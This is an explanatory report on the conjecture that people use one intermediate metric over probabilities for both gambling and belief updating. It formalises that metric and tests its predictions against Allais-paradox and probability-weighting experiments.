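# Do people use one metric over probabilities, and what would that mean for inferring their values?

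## What does it mean to use a single metric over probabilities?

The single-metric hypothesis is the conjecture that people have one internal sense of how far apart two probabilities are, and use it both to choose between risky options and to revise their beliefs when evidence comes in. The correct measure of distance is different for each task, so someone who had only one measure, somewhere between the two correct ones, would make mistakes at both tasks, and the mistakes would have the same cause.

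Whether people use a single metric over probabilities matters to anyone who tries to infer what people want from their choices. For example, someone might pay $2 for a ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000, which returns $1 on average. The buyer may enjoy gambling, may badly need exactly that sum, or may feel that a 0.1% chance is bigger than it is. An observer who doesn't know which explanation is right can infer little about the buyer's values from the purchase.

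### Odds and evidence

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely something is. Odds express this as the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, or p/(1 − p). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), a racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning has a 7/12 chance, about 58%. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so the horse's log odds are ln(7/5), or about 0.34. Log odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. They grow without limit as the probability approaches 1 and fall without limit as it approaches 0.

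Evidence changes the probability of a claim through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The same entry gives the example of a random American alive at the start of 2000. The probability that this person died during the year is 0.87%. Suppose we then learn that the person was 75 or older. Of the people who died that year, 57% were that old, compared with fewer than 6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10.

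Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, is very simple when one writes it in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying the prior odds of death, about 0.0088, by 10 gives roughly 0.09, and odds of 0.09 correspond to a probability of about 8%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

posterior log odds = prior log odds + ln(likelihood ratio)

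### Two metrics, both correct

A metric is a rule that gives the distance between any two points. The distance must never be negative, and it must be zero only between a point and itself. The distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, and going through a third point must never make the trip shorter. The plain difference, |p − q| (the probability metric), meets these conditions, and so does the absolute difference in log odds (the log-odds metric). The distance between 30% and 50% is 0.2 under the probability metric and 0.85 under the log-odds metric.

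If one accepts expected utility theory, the probability metric is the right one for weighing outcomes. The theory gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much the chooser wants it, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. Suppose an event has utility u, its absence has utility 0, and an action changes the event's probability from p to q. Expected utility then goes from pu to qu, so the importance of the change is u|p − q|, which depends only on u and the difference between p and q.

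The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a choice about whether to carry an umbrella. Staying dry with free hands has utility 10, getting wet has utility 0, and carrying the umbrella has utility 5 whatever the weather. If the chance of rain is 60%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 4, so the walker should take it. If the chance of rain falls to 50%, the expected utility of leaving it rises by 1, to 5. A fall from 10% to 0% also raises it by 1, from 9 to 10, because ten percentage points are worth the same anywhere on the scale.

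Equally strong pieces of evidence can change a probability by different amounts. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page from an online reference work on mathematics, follows a belief that starts at 50% and meets five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The belief rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%, so the first piece adds 17 percentage points and the fifth adds 3. In log odds, every step has the same length, ln 2, or about 0.69. The length would be the same from any other starting point, because the prior cancels out when the prior log odds are subtracted from the posterior log odds.

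Log-odds is the only metric, up to the choice of unit, that meets two conditions. First, how far a belief moves depends only on the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Second, two independent pieces of evidence pointing the same way move the belief by the sum of their separate distances. Likelihood ratios of independent evidence multiply, so the distance must be given by the logarithm, the function that turns products into sums.

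"Right" needs a small qualification in both cases. Philosophers disagree about how to measure the support that evidence gives to a claim. Some measures use differences and others use ratios, and they give different results on whether the same evidence supports an already probable claim more than an improbable one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The log-odds metric measures only how strong the evidence must have been to move a belief from one probability to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility (2022), expected utility is the prevailing theory of rational choice but faces several challenges, including one over how a rational person may treat risk. Neither dispute affects the arithmetic here.

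The same change in probability can be large on one metric and small on the other. Arbital describes a screening test for HIV in a population where about 1 person in 100,000 has the virus. The test detects 99.7% of infections and gives a false alarm for 0.2% of healthy people, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 500 and raises the probability of infection from 1 in 100,000 to roughly 1 in 200. This is very strong evidence, equal in log odds to a rise from 50% to 99.8%. But for someone deciding what to do next, the probability of infection has risen by only half a percentage point, about a hundredth of the rise from 50% to 99.8%.

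The table sets a few such changes side by side. Odds in it are odds against the claim.

| Change | Probability metric | Log-odds metric |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | 0.01 | infinite |
| 0.1% to 1.1% | 0.01 | 2.41 |
| 46% to 47% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 10,000:1 to 1,000:1 | 0.0009 | 2.30 |
| 10:1 to 1:1 | 0.41 | 2.30 |

A gambler should care equally about the changes in the top three rows, if the prize is the same. But going from 46% to 47% takes evidence only 4% more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, while going from 0.1% to 1.1% takes evidence about eleven times as likely. No finite amount of evidence can move a belief from exactly 0%. The changes in the bottom two rows each take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, but to a gambler the move from 10:1 against to even odds is worth about 455 times as much as the move from 10,000:1 against to 1,000:1 against.

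### The conjecture

There are countless other metrics on probabilities, including many that fall between the probability metric and the log-odds metric. A very small step in probability, of size dp, has a length of dp/(p(1 − p)) in log odds. That is 4dp at 50% and about 101dp at 1%, so the log-odds metric makes a small step at 1% about 25 times as long as an equal step at 50%, while the probability metric makes them equally long. An intermediate metric makes the step at 1% longer than the step at 50%, but less than 25 times as long, and it also lengthens steps at other probabilities near 0 or 1 by less than the log-odds metric does.

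The proposal that people might have such a metric comes from Donald Hobson (2019), in *Probability space has 2 metrics*, a very short post on the discussion forum LessWrong. (GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to the forum, dates it to 10 February 2019.) Hobson sets out the two metrics and their uses, and then imagines an imperfect agent that has neither. The agent has one metric, "something in between these two", and crudely substitutes it wherever the correct reasoning calls for either of the others. (Anyone who checks the algebra in the post should know that one identity in it has a wrong sign. With b for the log odds, the correct version is e^b + 1 = 1/(1 − p).)

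This agent's metric stretches the ends of the scale more than the probability metric does, so small changes near 0 or 1 seem more important to the agent than they are. It will give up more to go from no chance to a 1% chance than from 46% to 47%, because the first gap feels far larger. That gap is larger only relative to gaps in the middle of the scale, so doubling every distance would not change the agent's choices.

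The agent's mistake about evidence comes from the same metric, though it looks at first like the opposite mistake. Compared with the log-odds metric, the agent's metric shrinks distances near 0 and 1. Going from 10,000:1 to 1,000:1 therefore seems a smaller change than going from 10:1 to 1:1, and seems to need less evidence. Suppose the agent's metric gives the move from 10:1 to 1:1 a length of 1, and the move from 10,000:1 to 1,000:1 a length of one half. Suppose also that the agent has learned, from everyday cases near the middle, that evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 moves a belief by a length of 1. If it meets evidence of that strength while it holds a belief at 10,000:1, it will move by a length of 1 there too. It should stop at 1,000:1, but it will go well on towards 100:1. So the agent updates too far on weak evidence when a claim is very improbable and, by symmetry, when a claim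 is nearly certain.

No intermediate metric can avoid this tradeoff. One close to the probability metric will make the agent a decent gambler but a poor judge of evidence when probabilities are near 0 or 1, and one close to the log-odds metric will do the reverse.

Hobson connects each of these errors with a known human bias. For choice, the bias is the Allais paradox. In the version given in Yudkowsky's *The Allais Paradox* (2008), most people prefer a certain $24,000 to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but also prefer a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. No set of utilities can justify both preferences, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with a 34% chance of getting to play. A metric that stretches the ends of the scale could account for the paradox, because the step from 33/34 to certainty is at the very edge and gets stretched, while the step from 33% to 34%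 is well inside. But a plain liking for certainty, with no distortion elsewhere on the scale, would produce the same two choices, so the paradox doesn't favour Hobson's idea over that simpler explanation.

For belief, the bias is the one Yudkowsky and Nesov describe in *Privileging The Hypothesis*, which is singling out a hypothesis for attention when the evidence does not justify it. In their example, there is a murder in a town of a million people, with few or no clues, and a detective proposes that the police consider one Mortimer Snodgrass. This match is much looser, because the detective has no evidence against Snodgrass, and without evidence the probability shouldn't move under any metric. The conjecture predicts a mistake at the next step, when the detective gets some evidence. Suppose a witness reports that the killer had brown hair, as do Snodgrass and a quarter of the town. The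 likelihood ratio is about 4, so the probability that Snodgrass did it should rise from one in a million to about one in 250,000. A detective with Hobson's intermediate metric would raise it too far, and might start to treat Snodgrass as a serious suspect. Whether real people overreact in this way to evidence about very improbable claims is an empirical question, and Yudkowsky and Nesov's definition of the fallacy doesn't settle it.

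Hobson does not try to settle it either. The post contains no data and ends with the question of whether humans could be using only a single metric. Hobson also does not specify the metric, saying only that it lies somewhere in between, and the size of both errors depends on where it lies.

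## What would a person with one intermediate metric do?

Getting numbers from Hobson's conjecture requires a formula for the metric, a rule that turns distances into choices, and a rule that turns evidence into distances. This report introduces the formalisation below, and Hobson might have chosen another. A few of the results hold whichever formula one picks.

### A family of metrics

A simple way to get from the probability metric to the log-odds metric is to raise the log-odds stretching factor, 1/(p(1 − p)), to a power a, somewhere between 0 and 1:

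length of a small step = dp / (p(1 − p))^a

This is the probability metric when a = 0 and the log-odds metric when a = 1. Values of a between 0 and 1 give intermediate metrics. The distance between two probabilities p and q is the sum of the small steps between them. For a below 1, this distance is |f(p) − f(q)|, where f(p) is the length of the scale from 0 to p.

The halfway case, a = 1/2, makes a small step at 1% about 5 times as long as an equal step at 50%, against 25 times under the log-odds metric. Its formula is also fairly simple:

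f(p) = 2·arcsin(√p)

(The arcsine of a number is the angle, in radians, whose sine is that number.) The whole scale from 0 to 1 then has length π, or about 3.14.

Statisticians already use this metric, which they call the Fisher–Rao distance, to measure how easily two probabilities can be told apart from data. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 100 times to estimate its probability of heads. If the true probability is 50%, the observed share of heads will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. If the true probability is 1%, the typical error is about 1 point, so a difference of one point is much easier to detect there. The Fisher–Rao distance uses this typical error (the standard deviation) as its unit of length. *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance* (Miyamoto, Meneghetti and colleagues, 2023) derives the distance for n tosses as 2√n·|arcsin√p − arcsin√q|, which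 is the distance above multiplied by √n. With 100 tosses, the whole scale is about 31 standard deviations long. *Intrinsic probability distributions for physical systems* (Hung, 2014) quotes the physicist Wootters, who described much the same thing as the "maximum number of mutually distinguishable intermediate probabilities".

The value a = 1/2 is a sensible case to work through, and not only because it is a convenient midpoint. Miyamoto and colleagues explain that the Fisher metric is the only one of its kind, up to the choice of unit, that stays the same when one replaces the data with a summary that keeps all the relevant information (for coin tosses, the number of heads). According to *Information Geometry of Bounded Rationality* (2026), psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on the stimulus, uses the same formula for how well people tell similar stimuli apart. Neither point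 is evidence that people use the metric when they gamble or revise their beliefs.

### Weighing outcomes

Suppose a gamble pays a prize with probability p and otherwise nothing. Expected utility gives the prize a weight of p, which is the share of the scale that lies between 0 and p. An agent with an intermediate metric takes the same share but measures it with a different ruler:

w(p) = f(p) / f(1)

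For a = 1/2 this is (2/π)·arcsin(√p). Economists and psychologists call such a curve a probability weighting function because it gives the weight a stated probability receives in a choice.

For a gamble with several outcomes, the agent lines up the outcomes from best to worst, so that each takes up its own stretch of cumulative probability. An outcome's weight is the length of its stretch divided by the length of the whole scale. Since lengths along a line add up, cutting an outcome in two doesn't change the total weight. If the agent instead applied w to each outcome's probability separately, it would sometimes choose a plainly worse gamble. For example, a 10% chance of $100 would have a weight of 0.205, while a 5% chance would have a weight of 0.144. If we replace half of the 10% chance of $100 with a 5% chance of $99, the two prizes together would get a weight of 0.287, and the agent would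 prefer the new gamble even though it is worse.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, use the same device, which they take from earlier work by Quiggin and by Schmeidler. Prospect theory is their account of how people choose between risky options, and its first version had the problem just described. They also fitted a weighting curve to the choices of 25 graduate students:

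w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The table compares the curve for gains with the one that follows from a = 1/2.

| Stated probability | Weight if a = 1/2 | Tversky and Kahneman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.055 |
| 0.10 | 0.205 | 0.186 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.421 |
| 0.90 | 0.795 | 0.712 |
| 0.99 | 0.936 | 0.912 |

Both curves have an inverse-S shape, lying above p for small probabilities and below p for large ones. The match at 1% and 10% is rather good given that nothing in the formula was fitted to the data, though Tversky and Kahneman claim a good approximation only between 5% and 95%.

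Their explanation of the shape is also close to Hobson's. They call it diminishing sensitivity: a change in probability has less impact the further it is from impossibility and certainty. Tversky and Wakker (1995) build a theory on the same idea, that an event matters more when it makes the impossible possible, or the possible certain, than when it makes something more or less likely. For an agent with a = 1/2, raising the probability of a prize from 0% to 10% adds 0.205 to the prize's weight, while raising it from 30% to 40% adds 0.067. Hobson's conjecture adds the claim that the same metric also governs belief.

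The curves disagree most in the middle. Every metric in the family treats p and 1 − p alike, so each gives 50% a weight of exactly one half. A lopsided metric is possible, but a person who used one would react differently to the same forecast depending on whether they were asked about the chance of rain or the chance of no rain. Tversky and Kahneman report that all 25 of their subjects gave 50% a weight below one half, for both gains and losses. This is weaker evidence against a symmetric metric than it appears, because the fit could hardly have come out any other way. At 50% their formula reduces to 2^(1 − γ − 1/γ), which is below one half for every positive γ except 1. Answering the question would require data analysed with a more flexible curve.

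The behaviour at very small probabilities is more worrying, because w(p) is roughly (2/π)·√p there, so making a prize a hundred times less likely cuts its weight only by a factor of ten. In the case of the $2 ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, the prize gets a weight of 0.020, and an agent who valued money in proportion to its amount would pay up to $20 for the ticket. The same agent would pay about $640 for a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million, which is worth $1 on average. Real people don't reliably behave like this. Tversky and Kahneman warn that the weighting function is badly behaved near its ends, and that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether.

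### The Allais problem

The best-known version of the Allais paradox uses larger sums than Yudkowsky's. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. People commonly take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

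Give $0 a utility of 0, and let r be the utility of $5 million divided by the utility of $1 million. Under expected utility, someone takes the certain million if

1 > 0.10r + 0.89

which means that r is below 1.10. The same person takes the $5 million gamble in the second choice if 0.10r > 0.11, which means that r is above 1.10. No value of r meets both conditions.

Now take the agent with a = 1/2. In the first gamble, $5 million takes up the stretch from 0 to 0.10, $1 million the stretch from 0.10 to 0.99, and nothing the stretch from 0.99 to 1. Their weights are 0.205, 0.731 and 0.064. The agent therefore takes the certain million if

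1 > 0.205r + 0.731

or r below about 1.31. In the second choice, the 11% chance has a weight of 0.215 and the 10% chance a weight of 0.205, so the agent takes the $5 million gamble if r is above about 1.05. Anyone with this metric whose r lies between 1.05 and 1.31 will show the common pattern.

Tversky and Kahneman derive the general condition for this pattern. The step from 99% to 100% must carry more weight than the step from 10% to 11%. (They swap the 89% and the 1% when they apply the condition to Allais's numbers, but the inequality is right.) The agent gives the first step a weight of 0.064 and the second a weight of 0.010, so the condition holds.

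The conjecture can produce this pattern, but only if r is at most 1.31, meaning that the person values $5 million at most 31% more than $1 million. Tversky and Kahneman's median subject valued gains as if their worth were proportional to the amount raised to the power 0.88. At that rate, $5 million is worth 4.1 times as much as $1 million, and the person takes the gamble both times. Tversky and Kahneman's own weighting curve has the same problem, because it produces the pattern only for r between about 1.05 and 1.47.

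The range widens towards 1 to 2 as a approaches 1, but it never goes beyond 2, so no metric in the family can produce the pattern in someone who wants $5 million more than twice as much as $1 million. The figure of 0.88 comes from gambles for a few hundred dollars at most, and the appeal of money may flatten out much faster in the millions, but it would have to flatten very fast. Even if utility is the logarithm of total wealth, so that each doubling of wealth is worth the same as the last, r is below 1.31 only for people who own less than about $6,000.

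In Yudkowsky's version of the paradox, the agent shows the common pattern as long as $27,000 is worth between 1.02 and 1.12 times as much to it as $24,000. If utility is money raised to the power 0.88, the ratio is 1.11. So an intermediate metric can explain this version with a fairly ordinary utility function, while the version with millions requires an unusual one.

### Weighing evidence

A Bayesian adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to the log odds. Call this logarithm λ. The corresponding rule for an agent with an intermediate metric is to move a fixed length along the agent's own scale:

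f(posterior) = f(prior) + kλ

The constant k is the length that corresponds to one unit of evidence. It can be set by assuming that the agent learned from everyday cases near the middle of the scale, so that its small updates at 50% are correct. For weak evidence, Bayes' rule changes a probability p by p(1 − p)λ, and the agent changes it by k(p(1 − p))^a·λ. The two changes are equal at 50% if k = 4^(a − 1), so k = 1/2 when a = 1/2.

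Suppose the agent gives a claim a probability of 1%, then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. The prior lies at f(0.01) = 0.200. The evidence adds half of ln 2, or 0.347, for a total of 0.547, which corresponds to a probability of 7.3%. Bayes' rule gives 2.0%. The agent has reacted as if the likelihood ratio were almost 8 instead of 2. The table shows how the same evidence affects other priors.

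| Prior | Posterior under Bayes' rule | Posterior if a = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 22.6% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 4.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 | 3.0% |

In the middle of the probability scale, only a very precise experiment could distinguish this agent from a Bayesian. Near zero, the exact prior hardly matters. The agent ends up at a few per cent whether the claim started at one in a thousand or one in a million.

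For small updates, dividing the agent's change in probability by the Bayesian one gives the excess:

excess = (4p(1 − p))^(a − 1)

This factor is 1 at 50%. For a = 1/2, it is about 1.7 at 10% and about 5 at 1%. The jump from 1% to 7.3% is excessive by more than this factor because the evidence was strong enough to move the agent far from 1%. The agent also overreacts to evidence against nearly certain claims. If an agent at 99% meets evidence against the claim with a likelihood ratio of 2, it falls to 92.7%, while a Bayesian would fall to 98.0%.

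The assumption about k is the weakest part of this. An agent with a smaller k would underreact at 50% and overreact less at 1%, and with a small enough k it would underreact at both. So the conjecture predicts that people react more, relative to Bayes' rule, at 1% than at 50%, but not that they overreact to evidence about improbable claims. For a = 1/2, the reaction relative to Bayes' rule is 5 times as large at 1% as at 50%, whatever k is.

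The errors in choice and in belief are also tied together more tightly than Hobson's post suggests. Let S be how many times longer the agent's metric makes a small step at p than an equal step at 50%. This is the size of the distortion in choice. Let E be the excess in small updates at p relative to the excess at 50%. Then

S × E = 1 / (4p(1 − p))

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the agent. At 1% it is about 25, so an agent who stretches choices there by a factor of 5 must overreact to evidence by a factor of 5, and one who stretches them by a factor of 2 must overreact by a factor of about 12.6. This holds for any metric with smooth lengths, whether or not it belongs to the family, because the length of a small step is in the numerator of S and the denominator of E, so it cancels when they are multiplied. If the rules for turning distances into choices and updates are right, no single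 metric could describe someone whose choices and updates violated this equation.

### Where the scale ends

For every a below 1, the scale has a finite length. This makes the weights possible, since each weight is a share of the total length, but it causes a problem for beliefs. An agent with a = 1/2 who starts at 50% is only π/2 from certainty, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 23 takes the agent all the way there.

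Arbital's five pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, took a Bayesian from 50% to 97%. The first four take the agent to 67%, 82%, 93% and 99%, and the fifth overshoots the end of the scale, where the formula gives no sensible answer. If one keeps applying it, the sine starts to fall, and a sixth piece of evidence for the claim lowers the agent's belief to 94%. So the rule has to hold the agent at 0% or 100% when a step would overshoot. An agent already at 99% reaches 100% after a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

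The stop also makes the agent's final belief depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose the agent starts at 50% and sees five pieces of evidence for a claim, then five equally strong pieces against it. A Bayesian would end back at 50%. The agent reaches the stop partway through the fifth piece, so the rest of that piece has no effect, but the five pieces against the claim all count in full and bring the agent down to 42%. In the opposite order, the agent ends at 58%. Certainty could instead be permanent, as it is under Bayes' rule, but then five modest pieces of evidence would be enough to make someone certain forever.

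The reverse problem occurs at 0%. A belief of exactly 0% should stay there, but the agent treats 0% like any other probability, so a likelihood ratio of 2 moves its belief from 0% to 3%.

Moving a closer to 1 makes all of this milder, and makes the gambling worse:

| a | Weight of a 1% chance | Belief after a 1% prior and a likelihood ratio of 2 | Likelihood ratio that takes 50% to certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
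| 0 | 0.010 | 18.3% | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 12.7% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.064 | 7.3% | 23 |
| 0.75 | 0.171 | 3.6% | 189 |
| 0.9 | 0.320 | 2.5% | about 83,000 |
| 1 | none | 2.0% | none |

(Hobson's claim that the move from 10,000:1 to 1,000:1 seems smaller than the move from 10:1 to 1:1 is true all the way up to a = 1, but the amounts differ a lot. For the first move to seem half as long as the second, a has to be about 0.9. With a = 1/2 it seems only a twenty-second as long.)

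An agent with a = 0.9 judges evidence tolerably well, but would value a 1% chance of a prize at almost a third of the prize. As a gets closer to 1, nearly all of the length is concentrated at the two ends, and every probability between them gets a weight near one half. The agent then distinguishes only between impossible, possible and certain outcomes. At a = 1 the total length is infinite, so no interval is a definite share of it and the weighting curve is undefined.

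No formula can avoid this problem. If weights are shares of the scale, the scale must have a finite length, but it must be infinite if finite evidence can never make a belief certain. A defender of the conjecture could cut the scale short, so that the person treats any probability below, say, 0.1% as zero and any above 99.9% as one. This fits the warning that people sometimes neglect very small probabilities. But the log-odds metric still wouldn't work as a model of choice, because with those cutoffs it gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.17, about three times as much as Tversky and Kahneman's curve does. An intermediate metric with the ends cut off is probably the most defensible version of the idea, though it adds one more number to fit.

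### More than two outcomes

Both correct metrics also work for whole lists of probabilities, such as each horse's chance of winning a race. Under the probability metric, the distance between two lists is half the sum of the absolute differences in each horse's probability. Moving from one list to the other changes expected utility by at most this distance times the gap between the best and worst utilities.

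The log-odds metric uses the logarithm of each probability minus the average of those logarithms. *The Price of Relearning* (2026) includes a short proof that Bayes' rule is still addition in these coordinates, so a given piece of evidence shifts every prior by the same amounts. The distance between two lists of probabilities is the straight-line distance between their coordinates. It is called the Aitchison distance, after the statistician John Aitchison, and *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) gives its formula using the logarithms of the ratios between probabilities. For two outcomes, it equals the difference in log odds divided by √2, which only changes the unit.

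The halfway metric also extends to lists of probabilities. Miyamoto and colleagues give the distance between two lists, p and q, as 2·arccos(Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)). If each coordinate is twice the square root of a probability, every list becomes a point on a sphere of radius 2, and the distance between two lists is the length of the shortest path between their points along the surface.

The agent's updating rule is harder to extend, as the case of Mortimer Snodgrass shows. The witness's report of brown hair has a likelihood ratio of 4. It should raise the probability that Snodgrass did it from one in a million to one in 250,000, but an agent with a = 1/2 raises it to 11.6%. The same evidence fits 250,000 people equally well. If the agent went through them one by one, each would get 11.6%, and the probabilities would add up to about 29,000 instead of 1.

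The conjecture doesn't include a rule for moving all million probabilities at once while keeping their total at 1, so it can only describe someone who considers a single claim and lumps everything else together as its negation. This is roughly the situation that Yudkowsky and Nesov complain about, so the restriction fits the bias that Hobson wanted to explain. But it seems unlikely that a detective would go from one in a million to 11.6% because of a suspect's hair colour. With a = 0.9, the detective would reach only about one in 20,000, but would also have to be willing to pay $32 for a 1% chance of $100.

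## Do choices between gambles show such a distortion?

Researchers can't observe the weight a person gives to a probability, so they infer it from what the person would pay or give up for a gamble. Most start from the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person values exactly as much as the gamble. If someone values a sure $14 as much as a 5% chance of $100, the weight of 5% is the utility of $14 divided by the utility of $100. That is 0.14 if utility is proportional to money, and more if the first few dollars matter more than later ones, so every measured weight depends on an assumption about utility.

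### The measured curve

Tversky and Kahneman showed 25 students each gamble beside a list of sure amounts, and the students chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer list narrowed down where they switched. The table gives the students' median certainty equivalents for different chances of $100, next to the answers of three agents whose metrics belong to the family described above.

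| Chance of $100 | Students' median | No distortion (a = 0) | a = 1/2 | a = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 | $1 | $6 | $13 |
| 25% | $25 | $13 | $20 | $26 |
| 50% | $36 | $36 | $36 | $36 |
| 75% | $52 | $65 | $55 | $47 |
| 95% | $78 | $93 | $80 | $65 |

All three agents value money in proportion to the amount raised to the power 0.68. (Tversky and Kahneman's own estimate was 0.88, but a symmetric metric gives 50% a weight of one half, and only a power of about 0.68 then makes a 50% chance worth $36.)

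An intermediate metric fits the students' prices much better than no distortion does, but no single value of a fits at both low and high probabilities. The halfway metric comes within $3 of the students' prices at 75% and 95%, but its price for a 5% chance is less than half of theirs. With a = 3/4, the agent's prices almost exactly match the students' at 5% and 25% but are $13 too low at 95%.

A stranger utility function could fit the answers, because with only one prize we can pick a separate utility for each answer. Ruling this out requires varying the prizes as well as the probabilities. Gonzalez and Wu did this in *On the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function* (1999). They had ten people each price 165 gambles, combining each of 15 pairs of prizes with each of 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%. This let them estimate a separate utility for each amount and a separate weight for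 each probability, without assuming a formula for either.

The median weights had an inverse-S shape, and so did those of most of the ten people. Gonzalez and Wu then summarised each set of weights with a formula that has two adjustable numbers:

w/(1 − w) = δ·(p/(1 − p))^γ

Here γ controls how strongly the weight responds to the odds, and δ moves the whole curve up or down. If both equal 1, there is no distortion. The curve is symmetric only if δ = 1. For the median data, γ was 0.44 and δ was 0.77, so a probability of 50% gets a weight of 0.44, and the curve crosses the line where weight equals probability at about 39%.

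Tversky and Kahneman's formula could hardly have given a 50% chance a weight of one half, so their result is weak evidence about symmetry. Gonzalez and Wu's formula could have, but the estimated weight was still lower. Individuals differed a great deal, with γ between 0.15 and 0.89 and δ between 0.21 and 1.51. At those extremes of δ, one person gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.17 and another gives it 0.60. A symmetric metric can't describe either of them, whatever its value of a. Ten people are too few to establish how common such curves are, but enough to show that one symmetric metric doesn't fit everybody.

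A lopsided metric can describe both people. Any weighting curve w that rises steadily from 0 to 1 defines a metric, with |w(p) − w(q)| as the distance between p and q. So choices between gambles can't refute the claim that a person has some metric, but they can help to find out which one, and whether it lies between the probability metric and the log-odds metric.

Near the ends of the scale, Gonzalez and Wu's median curve does lie between the linear and log-odds metrics. It makes a small step at 1% about 9 times as long as an equal step at 50%, and a small step at 99% about 13 times as long, while the log-odds metric makes both about 25 times as long. If the conjecture is right, the equation linking the two kinds of error implies that someone with the median curve should react to weak evidence about three times as strongly at 1% as at 50%, relative to Bayes' rule, and about twice as strongly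 at 99% as at 50%. If people don't do this, the curve for gambles isn't the metric they use for evidence.

### The Allais pattern in real choices

Maurice Allais published his paradox in 1953 to attack the idea that a reasonable person must obey expected utility theory. His sums were so large that readers could only imagine the choice. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) used smaller hypothetical sums. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and 82% chose the certain sum. But 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400.

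Kahneman and Tversky found a similar reversal, now called the common ratio effect, by dividing both probabilities by the same number. When people chose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, 80% took the 3,000. When both probabilities were a quarter as large, a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the 4,000. Under expected utility, this change can't alter anyone's preference, because it divides both expected utilities by four.

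An agent with the halfway metric makes all four of these majority choices, even with Tversky and Kahneman's ordinary power of 0.88 for money. In the common ratio problem, for example, an 80% chance has a weight of 0.705, so the agent prefers the certain 3,000 if 4,000 is worth less than 1.42 times as much. Chances of 20% and 25% have weights of 0.295 and 0.333, so the agent prefers the 20% chance of 4,000 if 4,000 is worth more than 1.13 times as much as 3,000. At a power of 0.88 it is worth 1.29 times as much, which meets both conditions.

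These findings replicate well. *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision Under Risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) put Kahneman and Tversky's problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries. It found the original result for 94% of the items, though some effects were smaller, and confirmed 12 of the 13 contrasts the theory predicts.

The Allais pattern is less robust outside the original problems. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the pattern is fragile. It tends to appear when payoffs are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top prize. It is also more likely when the experimenter states the final probabilities outright than when one lottery leads to another. When the risky option gives equal chances of the best and worst outcomes, the pattern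 tends to reverse, with people gambling in the first choice and playing safe in the second.

An intermediate metric explains the role of the middle prize quite well, because it too produces the pattern only when the top prize isn't worth much more than the middle one.

The reversals are a serious problem for a symmetric metric that stretches the ends of the scale. Suppose the risky option in the first choice has a 10% chance of the top prize and a 10% chance of nothing. The reversed pattern requires the step from 10% to 20% to have more weight than the step from 90% to 100%. But in such a metric, a step that touches an end is at least as long as any other step of the same width. So an agent with this metric may not show the Allais pattern, but would show the reverse only by mistake.

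The common ratio effect depends on the probabilities too. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) asked 999 people to choose between a sure sum and a chance p of $30, where p was 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 90%. The sure sum was $1 more or $1 less than the gamble's average payoff. In a second version of each problem, they multiplied both probabilities by 0.2, so the sure sum became a 20% chance of the same amount. Among people who had to describe each option just before choosing, 74% of choices in the first version were for the sure sum. In the second version, the share for the 20% chance of that sum was 15 percentage points lower. The drop was largest when p was high and almost zero when p was low.

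The halfway metric would put the effect in the same place. With the ordinary power of 0.88, the agent takes the sure sum in the first version and the gamble in the second when p is 50%, 80% or 90%. When p is 10% or 20%, it shows no effect because it strongly favors long shots and gambles in both versions. For example, it would always choose a 10% chance of $30 over a sure $4. Real people in this experiment apparently didn't share this preference. Bernheim and colleagues report shares of safe choices above 50%, especially in the first version.

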